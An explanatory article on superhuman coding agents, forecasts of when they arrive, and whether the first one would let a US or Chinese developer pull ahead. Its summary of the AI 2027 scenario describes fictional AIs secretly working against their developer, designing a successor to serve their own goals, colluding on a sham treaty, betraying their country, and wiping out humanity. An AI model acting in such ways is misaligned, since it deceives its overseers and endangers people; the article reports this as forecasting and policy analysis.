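# Superhuman coding agents and the race between US and Chinese AI developers

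## What counts as a superhuman coding agent

A superhuman coding agent is an AI system that does the programming work of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. Many forecasters expect the first company with such an agent to use it in its own research and so improve its models faster. This is why the milestone is prominent in arguments about whether the United States or China will lead in AI.

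Companies train the models in what people usually describe as a race between two countries. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta and xAI also compete. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), ByteDance and Zhipu.

### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent connects the model to tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. Engineers call the connecting software a harness.

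Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message. One instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness sometimes has to replace the growing record with a summary.

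Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent told to fix a program's failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The last step matters most because it gives the agent evidence of whether the edit worked. If it didn't, the agent can try again without waiting for a person.

### Why developers aim agents at their own research

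Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of the daily work of AI research is software engineering. The typical tasks it lists include finding optimizations in complex software, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building interfaces. A company that builds a good coding agent can therefore use it in its own AI research.

The result that some hope for and others fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. It may have no clear starting date. OpenAI has made it an explicit goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next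 target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities at OpenAI, and agents do little of the high-level planning, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### The superhuman coder of AI 2027

The best-known definition comes from the research behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it employs. On average, each agent would have to do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

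Compute is the computing power a company uses to train models and to run experiments and agents. Because of the 5% cap, an agent must be inexpensive to run as well as skilled. An agent as good as the best engineer would not qualify if it were so expensive that the company could run only a few dozen copies within the cap. The other 95% of compute remains available for training, experiments and paying customers.

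The speed requirement applies to finished tasks, so an agent that writes code 30 times as fast as a person but spends most of the day on failed approaches does not qualify. The agents are compared with the company's best engineer, not a typical one, and they must cover every field in which the company's researchers have expertise.

At a company with 1,000 research engineers, 30 agents per engineer makes 30,000 agents. Each works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so together they do the work of 900,000 such engineers. They run on 5% of the company's compute, so each uses about 1/600,000 of the total.

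The figure of 900,000 measures the total amount of work, not how much sooner any one job finishes. A job that can't be divided into parts goes only 30 times as fast, because the other 29,999 agents can't help with it.

Cost and speed are an important part of the definition. Lifland and Jurkovic treat them as a separate hurdle that remains after an agent can do the work at human cost and speed. Their central estimates for clearing it are six and seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with ranges from one month to three or four years.

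### What a superhuman coder need not be able to do

A superhuman coder has to excel only at implementing experiments, which means writing, running and monitoring their code. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide research on AI software into this work and experiment selection, which means having ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results imply. Skill at selection is called research taste, and in the case they consider most likely, elite human scientists still supply it while directing large teams of agents.

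They expect AI to master implementation first because code is plentiful as training material and easy to check with tests, whereas the worth of a research idea may stay unclear for months. But the first superhuman coder may also be good at research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it will already be a full AI researcher or very close to one, and Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company. Neither forecast requires this research ability for an agent to count as a superhuman coder.

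An agent could count as a superhuman coder and still be poor at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents were given the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, but not the answers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. The sample was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

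### Automated Coder and the milestones after it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since changed its main coding milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

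The choice is between a company with AI but no engineers and one with engineers but no AI. The milestone could be reached without anyone losing a job, since engineers and agents may well do better together than either would alone.

The Automated Coder is also a much lower bar. In the company with 1,000 engineers, an Automated Coder using 5% of the compute has to match what those engineers would get done without AI, while a superhuman coder with the same compute has to match 900,000 copies of the best of them.

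The AI Futures Project has published little about why it switched, except that the new milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement. The structure of its model suggests a fuller reason. The model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, and its first stage ends with the Automated Coder, when human coders are no longer needed. The stage ends there because progress then depends mainly on taste and on compute for experiments. The older definition's two thresholds of 30, including 30 times human speed, are round numbers that don't mark any particular change.

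The superhuman AI researcher is the next milestone after superhuman coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone after that is top-expert-dominating AI, the group's term for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. By November 2026, the superhuman AI researcher had become the main subject of the group's forecasts.

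### Winning contests, beating experts, replacing engineers

News reports use "superhuman" for at least three achievements, and much confusion about how near the milestone is comes from mixing them up.

One standard is winning a programming contest, but contests resemble very little of an engineer's ordinary work. Contest problems are short and self-contained and have known solutions, and an automatic judge scores each attempt. Success depends almost entirely on speed and ingenuity.

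Beating hired experts on test tasks is closer to doing the actual job. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of realistic AI research tasks that human experts worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic treated the benchmark as exhausted once an agent scored higher than about 95% of the human attempts, then listed what that agent would still need to become a superhuman coder. It would have to work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, start from a vague description without ready-made tests for checking its work, and manage several interdependent projects. It would have to do all this on a leading AI company's particular projects, and then get faster and cheaper.

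The terms "superhuman coder" and "Automated Coder" are about replacing a company's engineers, and success on test tasks can be a poor guide to whether an AI system can do that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of task that AI systems can manage in different settings. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, they can manage tasks around 20 times as long as on a standard set of test tasks. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the length they can manage is two or three times shorter than on the standard set. By this measure, the same systems can therefore look 40 to 60 times more capable in one setting than in another.

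### How forecasters measure progress

The task length in that comparison is called a time horizon. The standard measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours. The model itself may take minutes or many hours. Some forecasters prefer an 80% success rate, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model.

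Time horizons are popular because they can be measured, but nobody knows how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. In 2025, Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Forecasters disagree just as much about the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

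The same research note favours more direct measures such as coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers code with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means the work takes half as long. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer this measure too, and extrapolate the growth of uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Uplift is hard to measure accurately. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so surveys of employees probably give figures that are too high.

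A progress multiplier measures how many times faster a developer's research as a whole improves its algorithms with AI help than without it, leaving aside growth in compute. If one week of research with AI yields as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Coding uplift can be far larger than the multiplier it produces, because experiments still take time to run and someone has to decide what to try next. For the same reason, as Lifland and colleagues stress, speeding up overall progress by a given factor is a much bigger achievement than making every employee more productive by that factor.

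### What a rival can take, copy or download

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, and they are often short enough for an employee to remember. A thief who gets only the weights has just the current model, while one who gets only the secrets can apply them to later models too but still needs the compute to train them.

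In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can collect those outputs without a break-in, for example by sending many questions to the stronger model's public service. The weights stay with the stronger model's owner.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Chinese companies have released many of their strong models this way, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private.

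A follower's distance behind a leader can be measured in time or in capability. Calendar lag is the number of months the follower takes to reach a capability after the leader does. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities on the same day. Either can change without the other. If both developers start to improve twice as fast and the follower stays three months behind, the capability gap doubles but the calendar lag stays the same.

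## Four views of what the first one would do to the race

If an American company gets a superhuman coder first, its lead over Chinese developers might grow until nobody could catch up. Chinese developers might instead stay a few months behind, as they have before. Some analysts think the result would depend much more on how widely each country uses AI than on which has the best model. Others think calling it a race is inaccurate and dangerous. Many people hold more than one of these views.

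### The leader pulls away

This argument rests on recursive self-improvement. A rival with weaker agents gets a smaller boost from it and falls behind even if its scientists are just as good. The leader can also keep its best models to itself, so rivals can't copy them without stealing them.

The fullest version is the AI 2027 scenario, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues follow two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. They present it as a forecast, with wide uncertainty about the dates, and don't endorse many of the choices its characters make.

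By mid-2026 in the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, some of it smuggled or out of date. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. Companies start to pool their discoveries under DeepCent, and most new chips go to a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. China still falls behind on algorithms because its weaker models help its researchers less.

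Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. It expects to succeed only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so it must either take the current model or wait for a better one that it may not be able to steal. It waits for Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and steals it in February 2027 with an insider's help. The US retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

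China gains less from the theft than it hoped. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain build Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But OpenBrain's progress multiplier is only 4, because research taste and compute for experiments are still scarce. OpenBrain then uses the copies to build training exercises in the skills Agent-3 lacks. The multiplier reaches 10 by June and 25 by August.

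In August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10. The lag is shorter than it was a year earlier, but the gap in capability is wider because OpenBrain is now progressing much faster. At OpenBrain's 2026 speed, about one and a half times the unaided rate, a six-month lag equaled about nine months of unaided algorithmic progress. At the speeds of summer 2027, a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months. A stolen copy of Agent-2 can't make up for that, mainly because OpenBrain has twice as much compute as the whole of China.

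By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety team also has signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings, one for a 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4 and one for a 6–4 vote against.

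In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American President refuses because his side is winning. Both countries give AI control of more and more of their industry and armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI replaces them both. The treaty is a sham that serves only the two systems, and in 2030 the new AI wipes out humanity.

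In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and investigate. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. The President then closes the main rival American projects and moves most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent and slowly retakes the lead. DeepCent's AI is disloyal and secretly makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI at China's expense. A bloodless coup overthrows the Chinese government in 2030, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

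China loses in both endings, and in the race ending so does the United States.

American officials also call a lead decisive, though they rarely mention automated research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that even America's large defence budget would not protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he concluded the United States can't pause because China won't. President Trump put it as "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

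The blog Noahpinion describes how a lead could be worth that much. If the best model can break into any computer system that a weaker model defends, a country with a large lead could wipe out the savings in its rival's banks. The rival couldn't hack back, because the better model would also protect the attacker's systems, and a nuclear strike would be a wildly disproportionate response. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other, and hacking with a superior model would lack that balance. The argument fails if AI helps defenders more than attackers, for instance by finding and fixing every flaw before attackers can exploit it.

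### How the AI 2027 story has held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, based on the story's numerical predictions. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

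The group thought the estimate that China lagged by six months was about right. One index of model ability suggested a four-month lag, but the group suspected this was too short, because it would have meant that China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, which the group doubted. The estimate of China's share of compute, 12%, also still looked reasonable, though the evidence was thin.

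The clearest wrong prediction about China was nationalisation. The group saw no sign that the government had merged the companies' projects or made a major push for compute. Its members said they aren't China experts, but thought they would probably have heard if either had happened.

The group graded its own predictions before the events that matter most for the race were due. The theft, the superhuman coder and the widening difference in research speed are all set in 2027. A good score so far supports the group's sense of the trends up to 2026, but it hardly tests whether automated coding lets a leader pull away from its rivals.

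### The follower stays close

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, argued in August 2025 that events had already contradicted the idea of a runaway leader. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports on his post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it. Sacks reasoned that if a leading model could improve itself fast enough to leave the others behind, companies wouldn't keep overtaking one another. But they kept doing so, and their models scored about the same on standard tests. The models were also becoming more specialised, and they still needed people to set their goals, supply context and check their output.

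Sacks was writing mainly about five American companies, and he acknowledged that the situation could change. But his argument extends to China, because whatever stops one American company from keeping its discoveries to itself may also stop American companies as a group from keeping theirs from Chinese developers.

American advances can reach Chinese developers through models and through people. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that American laboratories spend enormous amounts of compute on advancing the frontier, while Chinese developers can learn from the resulting systems. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian names two researchers who returned from the United States: Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But she disputes the argument about returnees, because she finds that most Chinese-born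 researchers in America stay there.

Chinese laboratories also have ideas of their own. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how a chip shortage has pushed them to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's V3.2 saves computation through sparse attention, which lets a model focus on selected parts of a long text instead of comparing every part with every other. Moonshot found a way to train a model to work with much less precise numbers, which take up less memory. Brookings accepts that distillation may explain some of the Chinese models' performance, but probably not all of it, since the laboratories publish reports on innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine.

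Supporters of this view can also cite Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while Washington kept tightening export controls. The paper also notes that in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month. On this evidence, it predicts that models will become commodities, with no single winner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

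Chinese developers have made similar claims for their own products. DeepSeek said its V4 Pro model was roughly level with the leading American models of the time, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre put it about eight months behind. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on turning such flaws into working attacks, against 78% for Mythos 5.

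According to The Decoder, Chinese developers have said, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, that their models already speed up their own research. If so, the feedback loop that might put an American company far ahead is also running in China. An American company with the first superhuman coder would then have a lead of some months before a Chinese company had one too.

A follower can also try to hold the leader back. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never let any country dominate AI. He presented China's control of rare earths, which many electronic products need, as a way to prevent that.

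### Wide use decides

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the largest shifts in power came from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every kind of work. In his account, inventing such a technology first brings only a modest advantage. The country that spreads it through its whole economy gains more, but this takes decades and requires a large number of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. This differs from a common account in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and taking the profits.

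Ding cites the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemistry but the United States became the leading industrial power. He argues this was largely because the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to use them. He also cites Japan, which took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

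The argument implies that a few months' lead in coding agents matters little. A superhuman coder inside one laboratory doesn't help a country's hospitals, factories or army until those organisations change how they work, which gives a rival time to catch up. The argument doesn't necessarily favour China, because Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

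Brookings sees China as deliberately betting on wide use of AI. The four biggest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, largely in the hope of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Chinese companies also build frontier models, but Brookings describes them as racing mainly for efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products such as phones, cars and robots. They give away model weights so that others will build on them, then sell services to those users. The government's AI Plus programme promotes AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care, and cheap manufacturing helps China put AI into physical products.

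Kyle Chan wrote in testimony for a US House committee on China that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. Those who stress wide use of AI deny that everything does. But China's course isn't entirely a choice. Brookings attributes it partly to the chip shortage and notes that some Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's founder, talk about AGI much as Americans do.

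### "Race" is the wrong frame

The US and China may not be running the same race if they want different things from AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) contrasts American innovation, driven by private investment, with Chinese innovation, guided by state planning, and concludes that the word “race” obscures the differences between their aims.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) goes further and asks what winning would mean. Different countries could lead in test scores, cyber defence, robotics, factory use and the training of engineers. Bauschard imagines a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems can't detect or repair. Such a system would give China a serious advantage wherever it placed in a general ranking. To matter, though, it would also have to work outside the laboratory and at scale, and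 its advantage would have to last after the rival released its next model.

Qian found the same vagueness in Washington. People told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could risk slowing down, but when she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the leader cannot decide when it is far enough ahead to be careful.

The vagueness is useful to people who invoke the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies using the race to win lighter regulation and military partnerships, among other things, but acknowledges that some who tell the story believe it. Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get it done.

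A different objection is that racing could be disastrous for both countries. Bauschard finds a contradiction in the argument of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warns that advanced AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever government has it. Being first is no victory if the leader can't control its system, as happens in the race ending of AI 2027.

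A large lead could also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Even so, Bauschard doesn't think the United States can simply stop while China continues.

Chinese officials have objected to American claims to leadership, but they haven't renounced competition. When US agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026, the Chinese government rejected the charge and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", The Korea Times reports. That month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten China's political security and help hackers attack the country, and named American models as examples. China's top leaders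 call for faster development and technological self-reliance, as well as risk controls and a global framework for governing AI.

Some people inside the American companies have similar concerns. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

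### Where they disagree

The same person can hold more than one of these views. Two months after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing on AI risks. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers testing models and communicating about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow down. Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, and he wants democracies to use their own lead to slow down. Noahpinion argues that America should stay ahead, partly because this would make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the leader to pull away, and they also depict the race as a way to lose everything.

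This is consistent, and the real disagreements are narrower than they seem, because the views are partly about different things: how AI research will go, what makes a country powerful, and what governments should do.

The four views differ partly on how much automated coding speeds up AI research as a whole. If the speedup grows from 4 times to 25 times within months, as it does in AI 2027, even a short lag becomes a huge difference in ability. If a lack of compute or research taste keeps the speedup small, a rival with slightly older agents would be about as close as before.

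The size of the lead at that moment also matters, and estimates for 2026 alone range from two to eight months. The follower's compute matters too, because a company that obtains an excellent coding agent still needs chips to run many copies and test what they produce.

Another question is whether the follower can keep learning from the leader. The leapfrogging that impressed David Sacks was among models sold to the public. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, so DeepCent has to rely on espionage and its own inventions. There are already signs that developers are withholding models. Anthropic finished training its original Mythos model by January 2026 but held back even the preview until April because of concerns about hacking, according to Noahpinion, and has said that it has better models in-house.

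The effect on the race also depends on how quickly a better model turns into power. Ding's examples unfolded over decades, while the contest in AI 2027 ends in about three years. If a lead in hacking or weapons design can decide the contest within months, widespread use won't have time to matter. If it can't, the country with the second-best model and the better-equipped factories may end up ahead.

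The last question is what the leader would do with its advantage, and what its rival would do when it saw that advantage coming. The leader could use a six-month lead for six months of safety work, or use all of it to get further ahead. The lead could also frighten the rival into acting first.

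## How close today's coding agents are

Superhuman coders don't seem to be decades away, and the arguments about the race would matter much less if they were. Coding agents have beaten the best human teams in contests, and on well-defined test tasks they usually do at least as well as skilled professionals. They are much less reliable at the everyday work of an AI company. Forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly that weakness will disappear.

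### Contests and test tasks

At the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. Later models can't improve on a perfect score, so this contest can no longer measure progress.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the work. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take the professionals longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

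A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced that January would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this made the measurements less precise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

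A new set of much longer tasks followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

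In January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought this was far too conservative. The November figure is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a different and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether she was wrong to change her mind.

A 27-hour horizon is also less impressive than it sounds, because METR times people who are new to each project, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. An engineer who already knew the project would need fewer hours.

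The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR tested models in November on work that requires judgment. The models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

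The way developers train models helps explain this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores, so this method works best where a computer can check the answer.

### Results on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

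The results vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. So some of the weakest results are in software engineering, which an Automated Coder would have to take over completely.

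Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures discredit forecasts based on test tasks. He finds that the longest real-work tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

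The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the success rate Naam chose. In OpenAI's October figures, success falls by only 11 percentage points when task length doubles. Agents evidently fail at many short tasks too, for reasons that have little to do with length, so they reach 80% only on very short tasks. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of a little over two hours, which is still only about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

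Agents also seem to be improving much faster at completing long tasks some of the time than at completing short tasks reliably. In October they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

Reliability matters because someone has to find the agent's failures. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that people need substantial effort to correct. An agent that succeeds half the time may save an engineer several hours or none, depending on how easy its errors are to spot.

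### How much time agents save

Coding uplift measures how much faster people finish their work, so it accounts for this checking and correcting. Estimates vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 with an average answer of about 4.

METR believes its figure is too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that required them to do some of their work without it. The survey probably overstates uplift, as staff surveys tend to. Some employees may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI.

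The two groups also used different tools at different times. METR (2026) was already discussing its new data in February, and Anthropic's staff had access to a model that wasn't yet public. Seven months before the April survey, Anthropic's employees had estimated the uplift at only 1.25, barely above the top of METR's range. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies may come from how quickly the tools improved between them.

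A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an existing AI model. This design doesn't rely on people's impressions or require them to give up AI. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That 1.8-fold speedup is relative to an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work AI does best.

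All of these studies find uplifts far below the one forecasters associate with an Automated Coder, about 20. How soon agents might reach that level depends on how fast their usefulness is growing.

### The forecasts of April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder. The first extends METR's trend, starting from the 15-minute horizon that the best public model had in early 2025 at an 80% success rate and assuming the horizon doubles every four and a half months.

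Lifland estimates that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, or 20,000 working hours. That is 80,000 times the starting point, so reaching it takes a little over 16 doublings, or about six years. Jurkovic's estimate is a month and a half, which takes ten doublings, or just under four years. The forecast then adjusts for the extra speed and lower cost that the definition requires, for AI's help with research, and for unreleased models being ahead of public ones.

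The second method, benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will saturate the RE-Bench research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
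| Overall judgment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each cell gives the forecaster's median date, which they consider equally likely to be too early or too late, followed by an 80% range. The forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down and no catastrophe interrupts it. Even in April 2025, the median dates in all three forecasters' overall judgments were later than 2027, the year in which the scenario sets the milestone.

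FutureSearch's date is later largely because it expected agents to take longer to handle real work. It expected the step up to large codebases to take 11 months at the 2024 rate of progress, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic each expected three. It allowed 18 months for the step to working without ready-made tests and from only a vague description, compared with Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. The low success rates at OpenAI are some evidence for FutureSearch's longer estimates.

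### Criticisms and corrections

The most serious technical criticism of the first method is about the shape of its trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4.05 and the one after that about 3.65. However many doublings there are, they never total more than 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1).

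On this curve, any AI system reaches an infinite horizon within 45 months. Reaching the ten-year horizon that Lifland requires takes 37 months, and reaching Jurkovic's month and a half takes 29, although Lifland's is 80 times as long. Starting from a much weaker model would also make little difference. The forecast therefore hardly depends on the ability required or on measurements of today's ability, a feature the blogger titotal criticized in June 2025.

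The AI Futures Project points out in response that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually bend upwards if such systems are possible. This justifies forecasting some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

Lifland's central estimates for the gaps in the second method add up to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, which would have put the milestone around 2030. His median was 2028 because the method assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. The code for this speedup had an error. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the milestone. Halfway there, the speedup should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error made the median about nine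 months too early.

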